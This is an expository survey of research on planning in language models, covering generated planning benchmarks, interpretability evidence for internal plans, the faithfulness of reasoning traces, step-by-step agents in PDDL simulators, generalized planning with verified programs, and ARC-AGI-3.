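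ALPSBench has 24 handmade domains that could help answer this. Their rules are new but their names are clear, which removes the reading problem. But Tantakoun and colleagues used them for a different task, in which models wrote the PDDL rules from an English description and a classical planner then looked for plans. The nine models tested, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, usually wrote valid PDDL, but the resulting plans rarely worked under the true rules.

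### Making up the rules at random

Writing 24 domains by hand takes a lot of work, and each stops being new once it is public. A generator can instead invent a new domain for every instance. In *Reasoning Core*, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2025) say that, as far as they know, theirs was the first planning generator for language models to do this.

The generator samples object types, facts about one or more objects, and actions with random preconditions and effects. For example, an action might require fluent_0(x) and fluent_3(x, y), make fluent_1(y) true and make fluent_0(x) false. The generator also samples the objects, the starting state and the goal. A classical planner then looks for a plan, and the generator can reject the instance and try again. One number controls the difficulty by adjusting settings such as the plan length. When a setting must be a whole number, the generator rounds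 randomly, so 2.3 has a 70% chance of becoming 2 and a 30% chance of becoming 3.

A planner can confirm that an instance has a solution, but the instance may still be trivial. The example in the 2025 paper has a single action, which has no preconditions and makes fluent_0 true of the object it is applied to. The goal is for fluent_0 to be true of two objects, so the solution is to apply the action to each of them, in either order.

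Requiring a longer plan wouldn't necessarily help. With 20 goal facts instead of two, the same rules require 20 actions but still no decisions. Nothing ensures that random rules produce dead ends or goals that interfere with each other, so a generator has to look for these or reject the instances that lack them.

The current version, described by Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) in a paper also called *Reasoning Core*, uses exact search to find a shortest plan and tests its generators for degenerate examples. They also checked two other collections of generated reasoning tasks and found serious faults in 13 of 105 generators in one collection and in nine generators in the other. One scorer gave full marks to any answer that wasn't blank. In a number puzzle, the generator drew the "greater than" and "less than" signs without checking them against its stored solution, so with the usual four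 signs only one stored solution in 16 satisfied them all. Planning tasks are safer in this respect because a checker executes the plan instead of comparing it with a stored answer.

In an intermediate paper also called *Reasoning Core*, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) tested GPT-5 on 200 tasks of each kind at an easy and a hard setting, and it failed more often at the hard setting on most kinds. Sileo and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored below 0.9 out of 1 on 32 of their 50 kinds of task with high reasoning effort. Only one of the 50 is planning in random domains, so this is weak evidence about planning. Reasoning mattered more than size on the 18 kinds that Flash nearly mastered with high effort. Without reasoning, Flash averaged 0.61 on them and V4 Pro, which is roughly five times larger, averaged 0.62.

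### When developers train on the generator

Lacombe and colleagues write in the intermediate paper that Reasoning Core is "immune to benchmark contamination" because every instance is new. New instances do prevent a model from relying on stored answers, but the team built the generator to produce training data and released millions of examples with it. If a developer trains a model on a Blocksworld generator, later instances from that generator are new only in the first sense listed in the table of novelty levels. They test how well the training worked, not how the model handles an unfamiliar kind of task.

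This is less of a problem for a generator of random domains, since the rules differ each time, but a model could still learn what the generated domains tend to have in common. Tantakoun and colleagues propose to keep the PDDL files of their domains private, score submissions on their own server, add new domains regularly and hide watermarks in the files to detect leaks. Testing on private rules is probably the safest option for outsiders, who usually don't know which generators a developer has used.

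*PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on generated tasks can also help with other tasks. PlanningBench, which has no connection with *PlanBench*, generates problems in ordinary language about timetables, work shifts, routes, production and emergencies, each with a checklist of requirements. The best model tested, GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, met 92.4% of the requirements on average but met all of them in only 63.2% of 467 tasks.

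Zhao and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on just 300 of these problems by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained it on a similar number of problems that people had written from scratch. The first two rows show the share of tasks in which the model met every requirement, and the last is an average score:

| Test | Before training | Human-written problems | Generated problems |
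|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 28.9% | 33.9% | 46.9% |
| ChinaTravel | 50.9% | 52.4% | 58.4% |
| Three instruction-following tests | 38.7% | 41.8% | 45.8% |

The amount of data mattered less than its design. An early batch of about 1,000 generated problems brought no clear gains and made the model worse at following general instructions. Zhao and colleagues suspect that too many different answers earned partial credit. They later favoured problems with a definite best solution. A comparison set with less emphasis on such problems raised the instruction-following average only to 39.5%.

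These gains are substantial, but they don't show transfer to entirely new kinds of planning. Routes and travel make up one of PlanningBench's six families of tasks, so the two travel tests closely resemble the training problems. The rise from 38.3% to 53.2% on Collie, a test of writing text under constraints, is harder to explain by similarity. The model may have learned to check every requirement before answering, which is useful in planning but different from working out a long sequence of actions.

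Two other studies found transfer when a language model works with a classical planner or solver. In *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), a model trained on seven domains was tested on four others, and its success rate stayed within about 5 to 8 percentage points of its rate on the familiar domains. The largest drops came in domains with disguised names. The model's job was to decide which planners and repair programs to call, and that decision may be much the same in every domain, which could explain the apparent contrast with what Belcamino and colleagues found.

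*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) trains models with feedback from a solver. It reports a large gain on Mystery Blocksworld and, without further training, improvements on logic questions, trip planning and scheduling. It attributes the gain to better translation of descriptions into symbols. Both systems seem to have learned something general, but the solver did most of the searching for plans.

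### A skill or more patterns

The optimistic view is that varied practice with a strict checker teaches a general skill. To succeed on many kinds of task, a model has to read the rules, keep track of the state and notice unmet requirements, and on this view those habits help on any task. The gain on Collie fits this view, as does an experiment in which Sileo and colleagues devoted a fifth of a small model's training tokens to tasks from their 50 generators. The model's score on a reading-comprehension test rose from 33.1 to 41.7, though its scores on three other reasoning tests improved by less than two points each.

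The other reading is that training on more generators teaches a model more patterns, so a new task more often resembles one it knows. This accounts for the zeros in Rover and Briefcase, and for the small gains where the test was least like the training. Sileo and colleagues also found that tasks a model had fully mastered didn't transfer better than tasks it had half learned. They suggest that full mastery may reflect a narrow range of answers more than a broadly useful ability.

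The second reading seems clearly better for small models trained on a handful of domains. Whether it is better for frontier models is less clear, because their training covers far more. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success in disguised domains that it didn't appear to recognise is some evidence of a skill, but those domains were public, so they may have been in its training data.

Adding training domains could distinguish the two accounts. If models acquire a skill, success on new rules should rise and depend less on how closely those rules resemble any in the training set, whereas if they acquire patterns, success should keep falling as the rules differ more from the nearest familiar domain. With random-domain generators, researchers can run this experiment on thousands of domains instead of ten. Lacombe and colleagues expect that learning such a broad range would take far more training than learning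 fixed puzzles, and they left large-scale reinforcement learning to later work.

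## What reasoning traces and network internals show

Success on thousands of new domains would be evidence of a planning skill, but that evidence would come only from final answers. Researchers can also study how a model reaches an answer by reading its reasoning trace or examining its activations, the numbers that a neural network computes between input and output.

A trace is evidence of planning if the answer depends on it, so that changing a step in the trace changes the plan to match. To study activations, researchers usually start by training a probe, a simple formula that predicts something from them, such as a later move. If the probe does much better than one given only the puzzle, the network has probably worked out that information, though it may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and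 so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, though counting in twos requires no planning. A stricter test is to alter the activations that seem to hold the plan and see whether behaviour changes as the altered plan predicts.

### A Sokoban network that forms plans

The best evidence that meets all these standards comes from a small network that plays Sokoban, not from a language model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies this network on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes. The network learned from rewards over 250 million moves, without seeing any text, and has no built-in search procedure or component for predicting what a move will do. It is recurrent, meaning it keeps activations from one step of computation to the next, and it runs its three layers three times before each move.

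Bush and colleagues guessed that the network might store its plan as a kind of map. For each square, they trained one probe to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both could also predict "never." Each layer has 32 activations for every square, and a probe only computes weighted sums of them, so it is too simple to solve Sokoban by itself. The probes did much better than similar probes given the board instead of the activations.

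When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, they saw connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at a time. In one level, the network formed a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it switched the target it had planned for a box. The researchers support their claim that the network evaluates its plans mainly with such examples, so that claim is less certain than their finding that the plans exist.

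They also built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the activation pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar strength. In levels where a box had two possible routes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. These tests show that the map steers the network, but since the "never" pattern was added again at every move, they don't show that a single edit would produce a lasting new plan.

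When researchers made the network stand still for five moves, its map predicted its later actions more accurately. In versions saved during training, the ability to solve more levels after a pause appeared along with the map. These gains suggest that the network was searching, since a fixed reaction to each position would not improve with waiting.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known evidence of planning inside a language model comes from poetry. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see how it chose the last word, they trained a more readable network to imitate parts of the model, using 30 million "features", many of which stand for a recognisable concept or word. Features for "rabbit"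 and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write towards "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. It usually built a sentence that fit the word. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote about the path of a lone white rabbit. In the carrot poem, the same kind of change had an effect only at the line break.

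Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the model doesn't always plan or their method misses some of its plans. They report that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Their result therefore shows that the model can choose a rhyme in advance, but not how often it does.

Open models seem to plan ahead less. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word both causes it to write that word and shapes the words leading up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar test. Hanna and Ameisen gave Alibaba's Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model must represent "accountant" in advance to choose "an" over "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly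 more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for "accountant" and similar words made "an" less likely. In couplets, the larger models represented a rhyme in advance but seldom chose the earlier words to lead up to it. Changing the rhyme features often changed the last word of the next line, but the rest of the line suited the new rhyme no better than the original line did.

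Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* that a probe can mislead on its own. In the largest models they tested from three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. Google's Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples, a rough figure based on only five pairs of poems. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched. Those two models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, so the information at the line break was present but had almost no effect.

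### From a rhyme to a sequence of actions

Planning a rhyme is very different from searching a state space. A couplet has one fixed requirement, at a known place, and many lines can meet it. Unlike a Sokoban player, the writer doesn't have to work out what state each choice leads to, compare sequences of choices or avoid moves that can't be undone.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) is a little more relevant because its tasks include finding paths. It reports that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task, and that models keep information about correct continuations other than the one they produce. A model needs this information to compare alternatives, but having it doesn't prove that the model compared them.

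*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* examines the activations of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, as it works on planning problems. The researchers gave it 300 four-block Blocksworld instances under various sets of misleading names. Every 200 tokens, they averaged the activations at recent mentions of each action. At first, the same action had quite different activations under different names. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, these activations grew more alike, so they came to reflect what the action does more than what it is called.

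The researchers then took activations from late in successful traces and added them near the start of new ones. This raised accuracy, and activations averaged over all the sets of names helped most. Most gains were small, but they reached about 10 percentage points for some names. Even random changes to early-layer activations helped, perhaps by weakening the words' usual meanings. The model that QwQ was built from adapted in nearly the same way when it read QwQ's traces, so reasoning training may matter mainly because it leads a model to write enough text to adapt.

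This is good evidence that a language model can learn what an unfamiliar action does while it works. The model needs that knowledge to plan, but the study did not test for a stored sequence of future actions like the Sokoban network's map.

When the names were random strings, QwQ recognised Blocksworld and wrote about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. The researchers suspect that QwQ's training data contained some version of the obfuscated puzzle. Random strings may therefore do little to obscure the puzzle for a model trained on similar versions.

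### Whether the written steps mean what they say

QwQ's trace gave a clue about what the model recognised, but traces can also mislead. Traces from large models are hard to check because they are long and written in ordinary language, and outsiders can't see the training data. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided these problems by training small models from scratch to find paths through 30 × 30 mazes.

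Each model had about 380 million parameters and trained on 500,000 mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of the search method A\* and the correct path. A\* repeatedly explores the square with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the distance travelled from the start and h is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. The trace records every square that A\* adds to its list of candidates and every square that it finishes with, along with g and h. A program can therefore check each step of a trace that a model writes.

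The researchers trained other models on swapped traces, so that each maze came with the trace of a search through some other maze. These traces had the right form but contained no information about the maze in question. The table shows results on new mazes of the same kind as in training:

| Mazes | Traces in training | Valid paths | Valid traces, among valid paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | none | 10.0% | – |
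| Without loops | correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | swapped | 83.3% | 0% |
| Loops allowed | correct | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Loops allowed | swapped | 89.1% | 0% |

The models trained on swapped traces did better than those trained on correct ones, although they never wrote a valid trace. They must have worked out the path in their activations, because they couldn't have got it from the trace. Further training that rewarded valid paths weakened the link between valid paths and valid traces even more. On mazes with loops, the model trained on correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its valid paths that came with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

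It is less clear why irrelevant traces help at all. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens may act like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely. The swapped traces may also have taught the models facts true of every maze, such as which squares are next to each other. And a mistake in a trace can cause a wrong answer if the model relies on the trace, but a model trained on swapped traces has learned to ignore their content.

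The experiment shows that a trace can improve answers without describing how the model found them. It doesn't show that this happens in frontier models, which are trained very differently, though the researchers got broadly similar results when they fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model. They accept that traces can have a meaning people can interpret, and argue only that traces don't need one.

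Other researchers agree that the wording is unimportant but think that the content matters. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats the tokens as a store for the state of a computation, which may differ from what they mean in English. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that removing everything except numbers and symbols from traces for tasks such as long multiplication had little effect on accuracy. It concludes that the text mainly serves to store intermediate results. This is consistent with the results of Sinha and colleagues, in which even very large models had trouble keeping running totals when they couldn't write anything down. A trace from an unrelated sum would have been little help to them. The content of a trace probably matters most when a task is too long for the model to solve in its activations.

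The length of a trace is not a reliable measure of effort either. The rank correlation between trace length and the number of steps A\* needed was 0.98 on familiar mazes but 0.02 on a different kind of maze. On grids without walls, the model found a path in only 5 of 100 cases and often wrote until it ran out of space. Valmeekam and colleagues had earlier found that the number of reasoning tokens o1-preview used in Blocksworld did not track how many states a search would have to examine. That is weaker evidence, because a solver can unstack the blocks and rebuild without searching.

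Kambhampati and colleagues point out that users of some commercial models see only a summary of the trace. A model's explanation after the fact can also be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

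### Eight component tasks

Researchers can also test the separate judgements that go into a plan, which requires neither reading a trace nor opening up the network. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *ACPBench Hard*, use eight kinds of open-ended question, and a program checks the answers. Here they are with examples from the instance with four coloured blocks, where red is on blue, yellow is on orange and the goal is to have orange on red:

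| Task | What the model must give | Example of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | every action that is legal now | unstack red from blue; unstack yellow from orange |
| Progression | the facts that an action changes | after unstacking yellow: holding yellow and orange clear become true; yellow on orange, yellow clear and hand empty become false |
| Reachability | a fact that can never become true | red on red |
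| Action reachability | an action that can never become legal | stack red on red |
| Validation | the first action in a sequence that breaks a rule | "pick up orange" while the hand holds yellow |
| Justification | unnecessary actions in a plan | moving red to the table |
| Landmarks | a fact that every plan must make true on the way | orange clear |
| Next action | an action that brings the goal closer | unstack yellow from orange |

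Kokel and colleagues report that, with a few exceptions, every model they tested scored below 65% on these tasks. The models even had trouble listing all the legal actions. This doesn't contradict the high scores on whole plans, because a model can write a valid plan without knowing every alternative. But a solver that searches would need to know which actions it can choose from.

### Two abilities that grow at different rates

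The eight tasks may test one general planning ability at different levels of difficulty, or several abilities. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' abilities and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. They gave 130 questions from each task, 1,040 in all, to 11 open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families. The models had up to 27 billion parameters and answered both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

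The simplest version gives each model i one ability, θᵢ, and each question j one difficulty, bⱼ. The probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If its ability is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Huang and colleagues compared this with versions that have up to four abilities. The version with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity has two, and multiplies their probabilities:

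p = σ(θᵢ₁ − bⱼ₁) × σ(θᵢ₂ − bⱼ₂)

Because the two factors are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the factors are 0.95 and 0.10, the model succeeds 9.5% of the time, and raising the 0.95 to 0.99 increases this only to 9.9%. A version that added the abilities, so that one could compensate for the other, predicted answers hardly better than the version with a single ability.

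Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities. Operational reasoning covers tracking actions and matters most for applicability, progression and validation. Structural enumeration covers judging what is reachable and matters most for landmarks and the two reachability tasks. In the Qwen3.5 models, the estimated effect of model size (on a logarithmic scale) was 4.34 for operational reasoning and 0.07 for structural enumeration. Step-by-step reasoning raised operational reasoning by 1.81 and changed structural enumeration by −0.39.

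Knowing that a fact can never become true is harder than listing the legal actions, which only requires checking preconditions in one state. A solver has to rule out every possible sequence of actions, which is in general as hard as deciding whether a plan exists. Models succeeded less than 3% of the time when they had to name an unreachable action. They scored about 63% on yes-or-no questions about such actions, where guessing would give 50%.

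To test whether models fail because they can't enumerate states, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B the results of a complete search. This raised its reachability score from 56.9% to 70.0%, but it raised action reachability only from 6.9% to 10.0% and did not change its landmarks score. A general memory aid improved landmarks from 53.8% to 65.4%. The explanation therefore fits reachability well, but the three tasks may not depend on a single ability.

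Huang and colleagues trained a probe to judge from a model's activations whether a proposed answer was correct. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own judgments, and the gap was especially large for progression. As with the rhymes, the models seem to contain information that they don't use, so some of their failures may not be due to a lack of ability.

All the models were small by 2026 standards, and Huang and colleagues accept that larger ones may behave differently. But Zhang and colleagues' Sokoban results suggest that newer models are still better at tracking single moves than at predicting dead ends.

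## Agents that act, check and write programs

A model that writes a whole plan in advance has to predict the result of every move. An agent that acts one step at a time can look at the result instead, so it has less to keep track of. This is probably why GPT-6.1 Sol solved more Sokoban levels when it could look at the board every few moves. But the agent may be unable to undo a bad move, which a model planning in advance could still revise. Acting step by step tests whether an agent looks ahead before moves it can't undo, and whether it notices when it can't reach the goal.

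### A spanner left behind

An agent can make a task impossible to complete without breaking any rule. In the example instance in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, from the Spanner domain, Bob starts in a shed and has to tighten two nuts at a gate. A one-way path leads from the shed through locations 1 and 2 to the gate, and each of these two locations has one spanner that works only once. If Bob leaves either spanner behind, he can't go back for it and can't tighten both nuts.

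From the shed, Bob can only walk to location 1, so the first real choice comes there. A greedy agent that just wants to get closer to the nuts walks on:

| Step | Action | Loose nuts | Usable spanners that Bob holds or can still reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | walk to location 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | walk to location 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | pick up the spanner there | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | walk to the gate | 2 | 1 |
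| 5 | tighten one nut | 1 | 0 |

After step 5, Bob has no legal action left. The mistake was step 2, but a simulator accepts that step like any other. The agent could have noticed the problem as soon as it reached location 2, but only by comparing the number of nuts with the number of spanners ahead.

The usual estimates of distance to the goal don't reveal the mistake either. An estimate like FF's treats spanners as reusable, so it predicts four more actions whether Bob picks up the spanner at location 1 or walks past it. In fact, Bob needs five more actions after picking it up and can't reach the goal after walking past it.

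An agent that makes such a mistake fails if the test allows only one attempt. If the agent can restart, it may remember to take both spanners the next time.

### Stepping through Blocksworld

*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PyPDDLEngine, a simulator that a language model can operate through tool calls. The model can look up the current state, list the legal actions, take one, review its past actions, check a complete plan, or return to the start and try again. After each action, it receives the new state and learns whether it has reached the goal.

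The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, on 102 Blocksworld instances from the planning competitions, with a limit of 180 seconds per instance. In the direct version, Haiku wrote a complete plan. If the plan failed the check, Haiku wrote a new one from scratch, without feedback on the error. In the other version, it worked step by step in the simulator. They also ran the classical planner Fast Downward for comparison, in two settings: one stops at the first plan it finds, and the other uses the remaining time to look for shorter plans.

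| Method | Solved | Ran out of time | Gave up | Tokens per solved instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward, either setting | 87 (85.3%) | 15 | 0 | – |
| Haiku, complete plans | 65 (63.7%) | 37 | 0 | 44,705 |
| Haiku, step by step | 68 (66.7%) | 28 | 6 | 254,796 |

Haiku tried each instance only once with each method, so a lead of three instances could easily be luck. The step-by-step version also used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution.

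Göbel and colleagues think that the feedback helped so little because it confirmed only that an action was legal, not that it brought the agent closer to the goal. A programmer's failed test, by contrast, shows that something is wrong and often where. This is plausible, but the direct version also had outside help, because the checker rejected its bad plans and let it try again. On the instances it never solved, it typically made 15 attempts. The study therefore compares many quick guesses with one slower exploration, and doesn't show how much feedback adds to a single attempt.

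The researchers suggest including an estimated distance to the goal in the feedback. That would probably help in Blocksworld, where the hand can undo every move. In Spanner, it could make an agent more likely to walk past the spanner.

All the methods solved 49 of the instances, and on most of these Haiku's plans were shorter than those from the Fast Downward setting that keeps looking for improvements. In one group of moderately hard instances, Haiku's complete plans averaged 78 actions, compared with 93 for Fast Downward's improved plans. Göbel and colleagues suspect that Haiku was recalling solutions from its training data, partly because stepping through the simulator didn't shorten its plans. But a solver could also produce short plans for instances it hadn't seen by moving each block straight to its final place whenever possible. Testing on newly generated instances could have helped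 distinguish between these explanations.

### When an illegal action ends the attempt

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues set stricter rules in a study from October 2026. They wrote 50 tasks in ordinary English and used a hidden PDDL version of each to check every action. The tasks come from Blocksworld, Logistics, Gripper (a robot carries balls between rooms) and two new domains, one about assigning internet traffic to servers and one about assigning patients to hospital beds. Forty of the tasks can be solved, and their shortest plans have 2 to 63 actions.

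Four older models that don't write long reasoning traces attempted the tasks. They were chosen because the techniques being tested were designed for such models. In the offline version, each model wrote complete plans using six prompting strategies. In the online version, they acted step by step in three agent designs. An agent could ask for the current state at any time, but after an action it received only an acknowledgement. One illegal action ended the attempt.

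All four models did worse when they acted. The table shows the share of solvable tasks that each model solved with its best strategy or design:

| Model | Complete plan | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 12.5% |

In principle, acting can't be harder than planning offline, because an agent can read the whole task in four tool calls, write a complete plan as it would offline, and then carry it out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that this agent does at least as well as the offline planner if it has enough calls, and the call limit left room for every successful offline plan. The rule about illegal actions doesn't explain the gap either, because a single illegal action also invalidates an offline plan.

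The agents checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions, and in 58% of the attempts in which they acted at all, they never checked it. Illegal actions ended about two thirds of the attempts on solvable tasks. But the offline planners couldn't check the state at all and still did better, so the lack of checking can't fully explain the agents' failures. The researchers think the agents were overconfident and committed to each action before they had a complete plan.

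One agent design added a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each action before it was carried out. The critic had no direct access to the state, and illegal actions remained almost as common as without it. Its rejections also used up tool calls, so 15% of these attempts reached the tool-call limit. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend using a validator to block illegal actions, as in LLM-Modulo, but they didn't test whether agents would recover after being blocked.

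These results are hard to compare with the Sokoban gains because GPT-6.1 Sol is a much newer model. It also received the new position automatically after every few moves. The option to check was of little use, at least for the older models.

Acting also cost more, averaging 3.1 cents per attempt against 0.7 cents for offline planning. Tree of Thoughts, in which the model scores several partial plans and continues with the best ones, was the most expensive offline strategy. It used about 22 times as many tokens as a simple prompt and did worse for three of the four models. Asking the model to reason first seemed to help three of them, but with only 40 solvable tasks, none of the gains was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Results depended more on the model than on the strategy.

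### Knowing when to give up

The other ten tasks had no solution. The researchers made them by slightly changing solvable tasks, for example by removing the only truck in the destination city or by asking for a circular tower of blocks. The systems recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts. More than half of the offline successes came from one task, in which the robot could never pick up a ball.

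Recognising an unsolvable task takes the kind of judgement about reachability that Huang and colleagues also found difficult for small models. The rules of the test probably also lowered the online score. In about nine out of ten missed cases, the agent took an illegal action, which ended the attempt before it could conclude that the task was unsolvable.

The systems made the opposite mistake, calling a solvable task impossible, only once in 1,440 attempts. Haiku did so more often in PyPDDLEngine, where it gave up on six of 102 instances. At least four of those were solvable, because Haiku solved them when it wrote complete plans. The other two almost certainly were as well, since unstacking all the blocks and rebuilding works for any Blocksworld goal that doesn't contradict itself.

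A claim that no plan exists is also harder to check than a plan, because confirming it may require searching every reachable state. Test designers therefore need to include tasks they already know to be impossible. Without them, a test would not penalize a model for never reporting that a task is impossible.

### One program for a whole domain

A model can also avoid choosing actions one at a time by writing a program that chooses them. In generalized planning, the aim is a single program that takes any instance of a domain and returns a valid plan for it. For Spanner, an outline of the program is short:

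```
for each location between the shed and the gate:
    walk there and pick up every spanner
walk to the gate
for each loose nut:
    tighten it with an unused spanner
```

This program works for 2 nuts or 250, and it always collects every spanner. Most of the model's computation is also done once per domain, whereas a model that writes plans directly has to start again for every instance.

Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, improved on an earlier method in which a model described a strategy in English and then turned it into Python, so that any mistake in the strategy carried over into the program. They have the model write the strategy as pseudocode, an informal outline like the one above, and debug it before writing the Python. Pseudocode doesn't run on a computer, so a language model follows it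 to write plans for a few small instances, and VAL checks the plans. If a plan fails, the model must identify which part of the pseudocode caused the failure, and explain why, before correcting it. In Logistics, for example, the first version took packages to the airport by truck but left out unloading them before loading the plane.

The model then translates the corrected pseudocode into Python and debugs the program in a similar way. If the program still fails some of the small instances, the system repeats the translation with an example's facts in a different order, then keeps the best program.

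The best model, from DeepSeek, wrote programs that solved an average of 82% of test instances across 17 domains. In 14 domains, at least one of three runs produced a program that solved every test instance. The researchers verified by hand that these programs work for every instance the domain's generator can produce.

*Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (September 2026) replaces the manual check with a proof in Lean, a programming language that can verify proofs. The proof shows that, for every starting state and goal that meet certain constraints, each action in the program's plan is legal when it is taken and the final state satisfies the goal. Unlike a test set, the proof covers infinitely many instances.

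GPT-5.6 Sol proved the theorem for 12 of the 13 domains in the study. In seven, it wrote the whole proof at once and corrected it over a few rounds. In the other six, it replied that the proof was too complex to write at once, so the researchers had it sketch the proof as a series of smaller statements and prove them separately. This worked for all of these except Transport, whose program still solved all the easy and medium instances from the 2023 Learning Track. For each of the 12 proved domains, writing the program and its proof took 9 to 54 minutes.

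The model had considerable help. People wrote the constraints, such as having at least as many spanners as nuts, and listed useful facts that hold in every state. The researchers also supplied strategies, which they took from Stein and colleagues and corrected where necessary. The study therefore tests whether a model can implement a strategy and prove that it works, not whether it can find one.

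Even so, Rovers is one of the 12 domains with a proven program, although Gemini 3.1 Pro failed most Rovers instances when it had to write out the plans. The models differed, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't have to find the strategy. But the contrast suggests that a workable strategy for Rovers is within reach, and that a large part of the difficulty is carrying it out over a long plan, which fits the execution view.

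The proofs don't guarantee short plans, and neither study includes Sokoban, where a program would have to search.

### Whether the solver's work counts

Suppose an agent solves a Sokoban level by writing and running a search program. The program compared the possible pushes, so the model didn't have to. Whether this counts as the model's own planning depends on which decisions the model left to the program.

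The Spanner program leaves nothing important to decide. If a model works out the strategy from the rules alone, such a program is arguably better evidence of planning than one valid plan, because it also has to work on instances the model hasn't seen. A program based on a remembered strategy is much weaker evidence, and the Tower of Hanoi programs that Lawsen collected may have been of this kind. Hints in the prompt also weaken the evidence. In the method that Stein and colleagues improved, the prompt stated that the domain had a simple strategy that needed no search, which is much of what a solver would otherwise have to discover.

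When a model writes a search program, the program chooses the actions, so the model doesn't have to work out which ones lead to the goal. The model has to state the rules correctly and know a standard algorithm, though it doesn't need the algorithm if it calls an existing planner such as Fast Downward. Describing a task correctly still takes skill, and GPT-5-mini often failed at it by giving a planner Sokoban corridors of the wrong length.

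The main reason to test a model without a solver is to find out whether training has taught it to look ahead. If a test allows solvers, a high score may reflect decades of research on search algorithms more than anything the model learned. The ability to look ahead also matters for tasks such as negotiating a contract, where nobody can write down all the rules a solver would need, so the model has to anticipate consequences by itself.

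The case for testing the whole system is that people increasingly use models with tools. An agent that can run code can write a search program for any task whose rules it can state precisely, so the model's score without tools may greatly understate what the agent can do. Whether the model or a program did the search makes no difference to someone who depends on the result.

Testing the bare model shows whether it can work out a sequence of actions, while testing the whole system shows whether people can rely on that system to reach the goal, so neither score can replace the other. Running both tests on the same instances would be most informative, because the difference between the scores would show how much the tools contribute.

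### Games with undisclosed rules

All these agents could read the rules before they acted. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the agent isn't given the rules. It sees a 64 × 64 grid and a list of available actions, and has to discover what the actions do and how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones are harder puzzles that require the agent to combine what it has discovered.

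According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper on the test, an agent's score on a level is based on the square of its efficiency compared with people playing for the first time. If the human baseline is 20 actions and the agent needs 40, it gets (20/40)² = 25% for that level. Exploratory actions count towards the total, so exploring can lower the score. An agent that reaches a dead end can restart the level, as it can at any time, but the restart counts as an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026).

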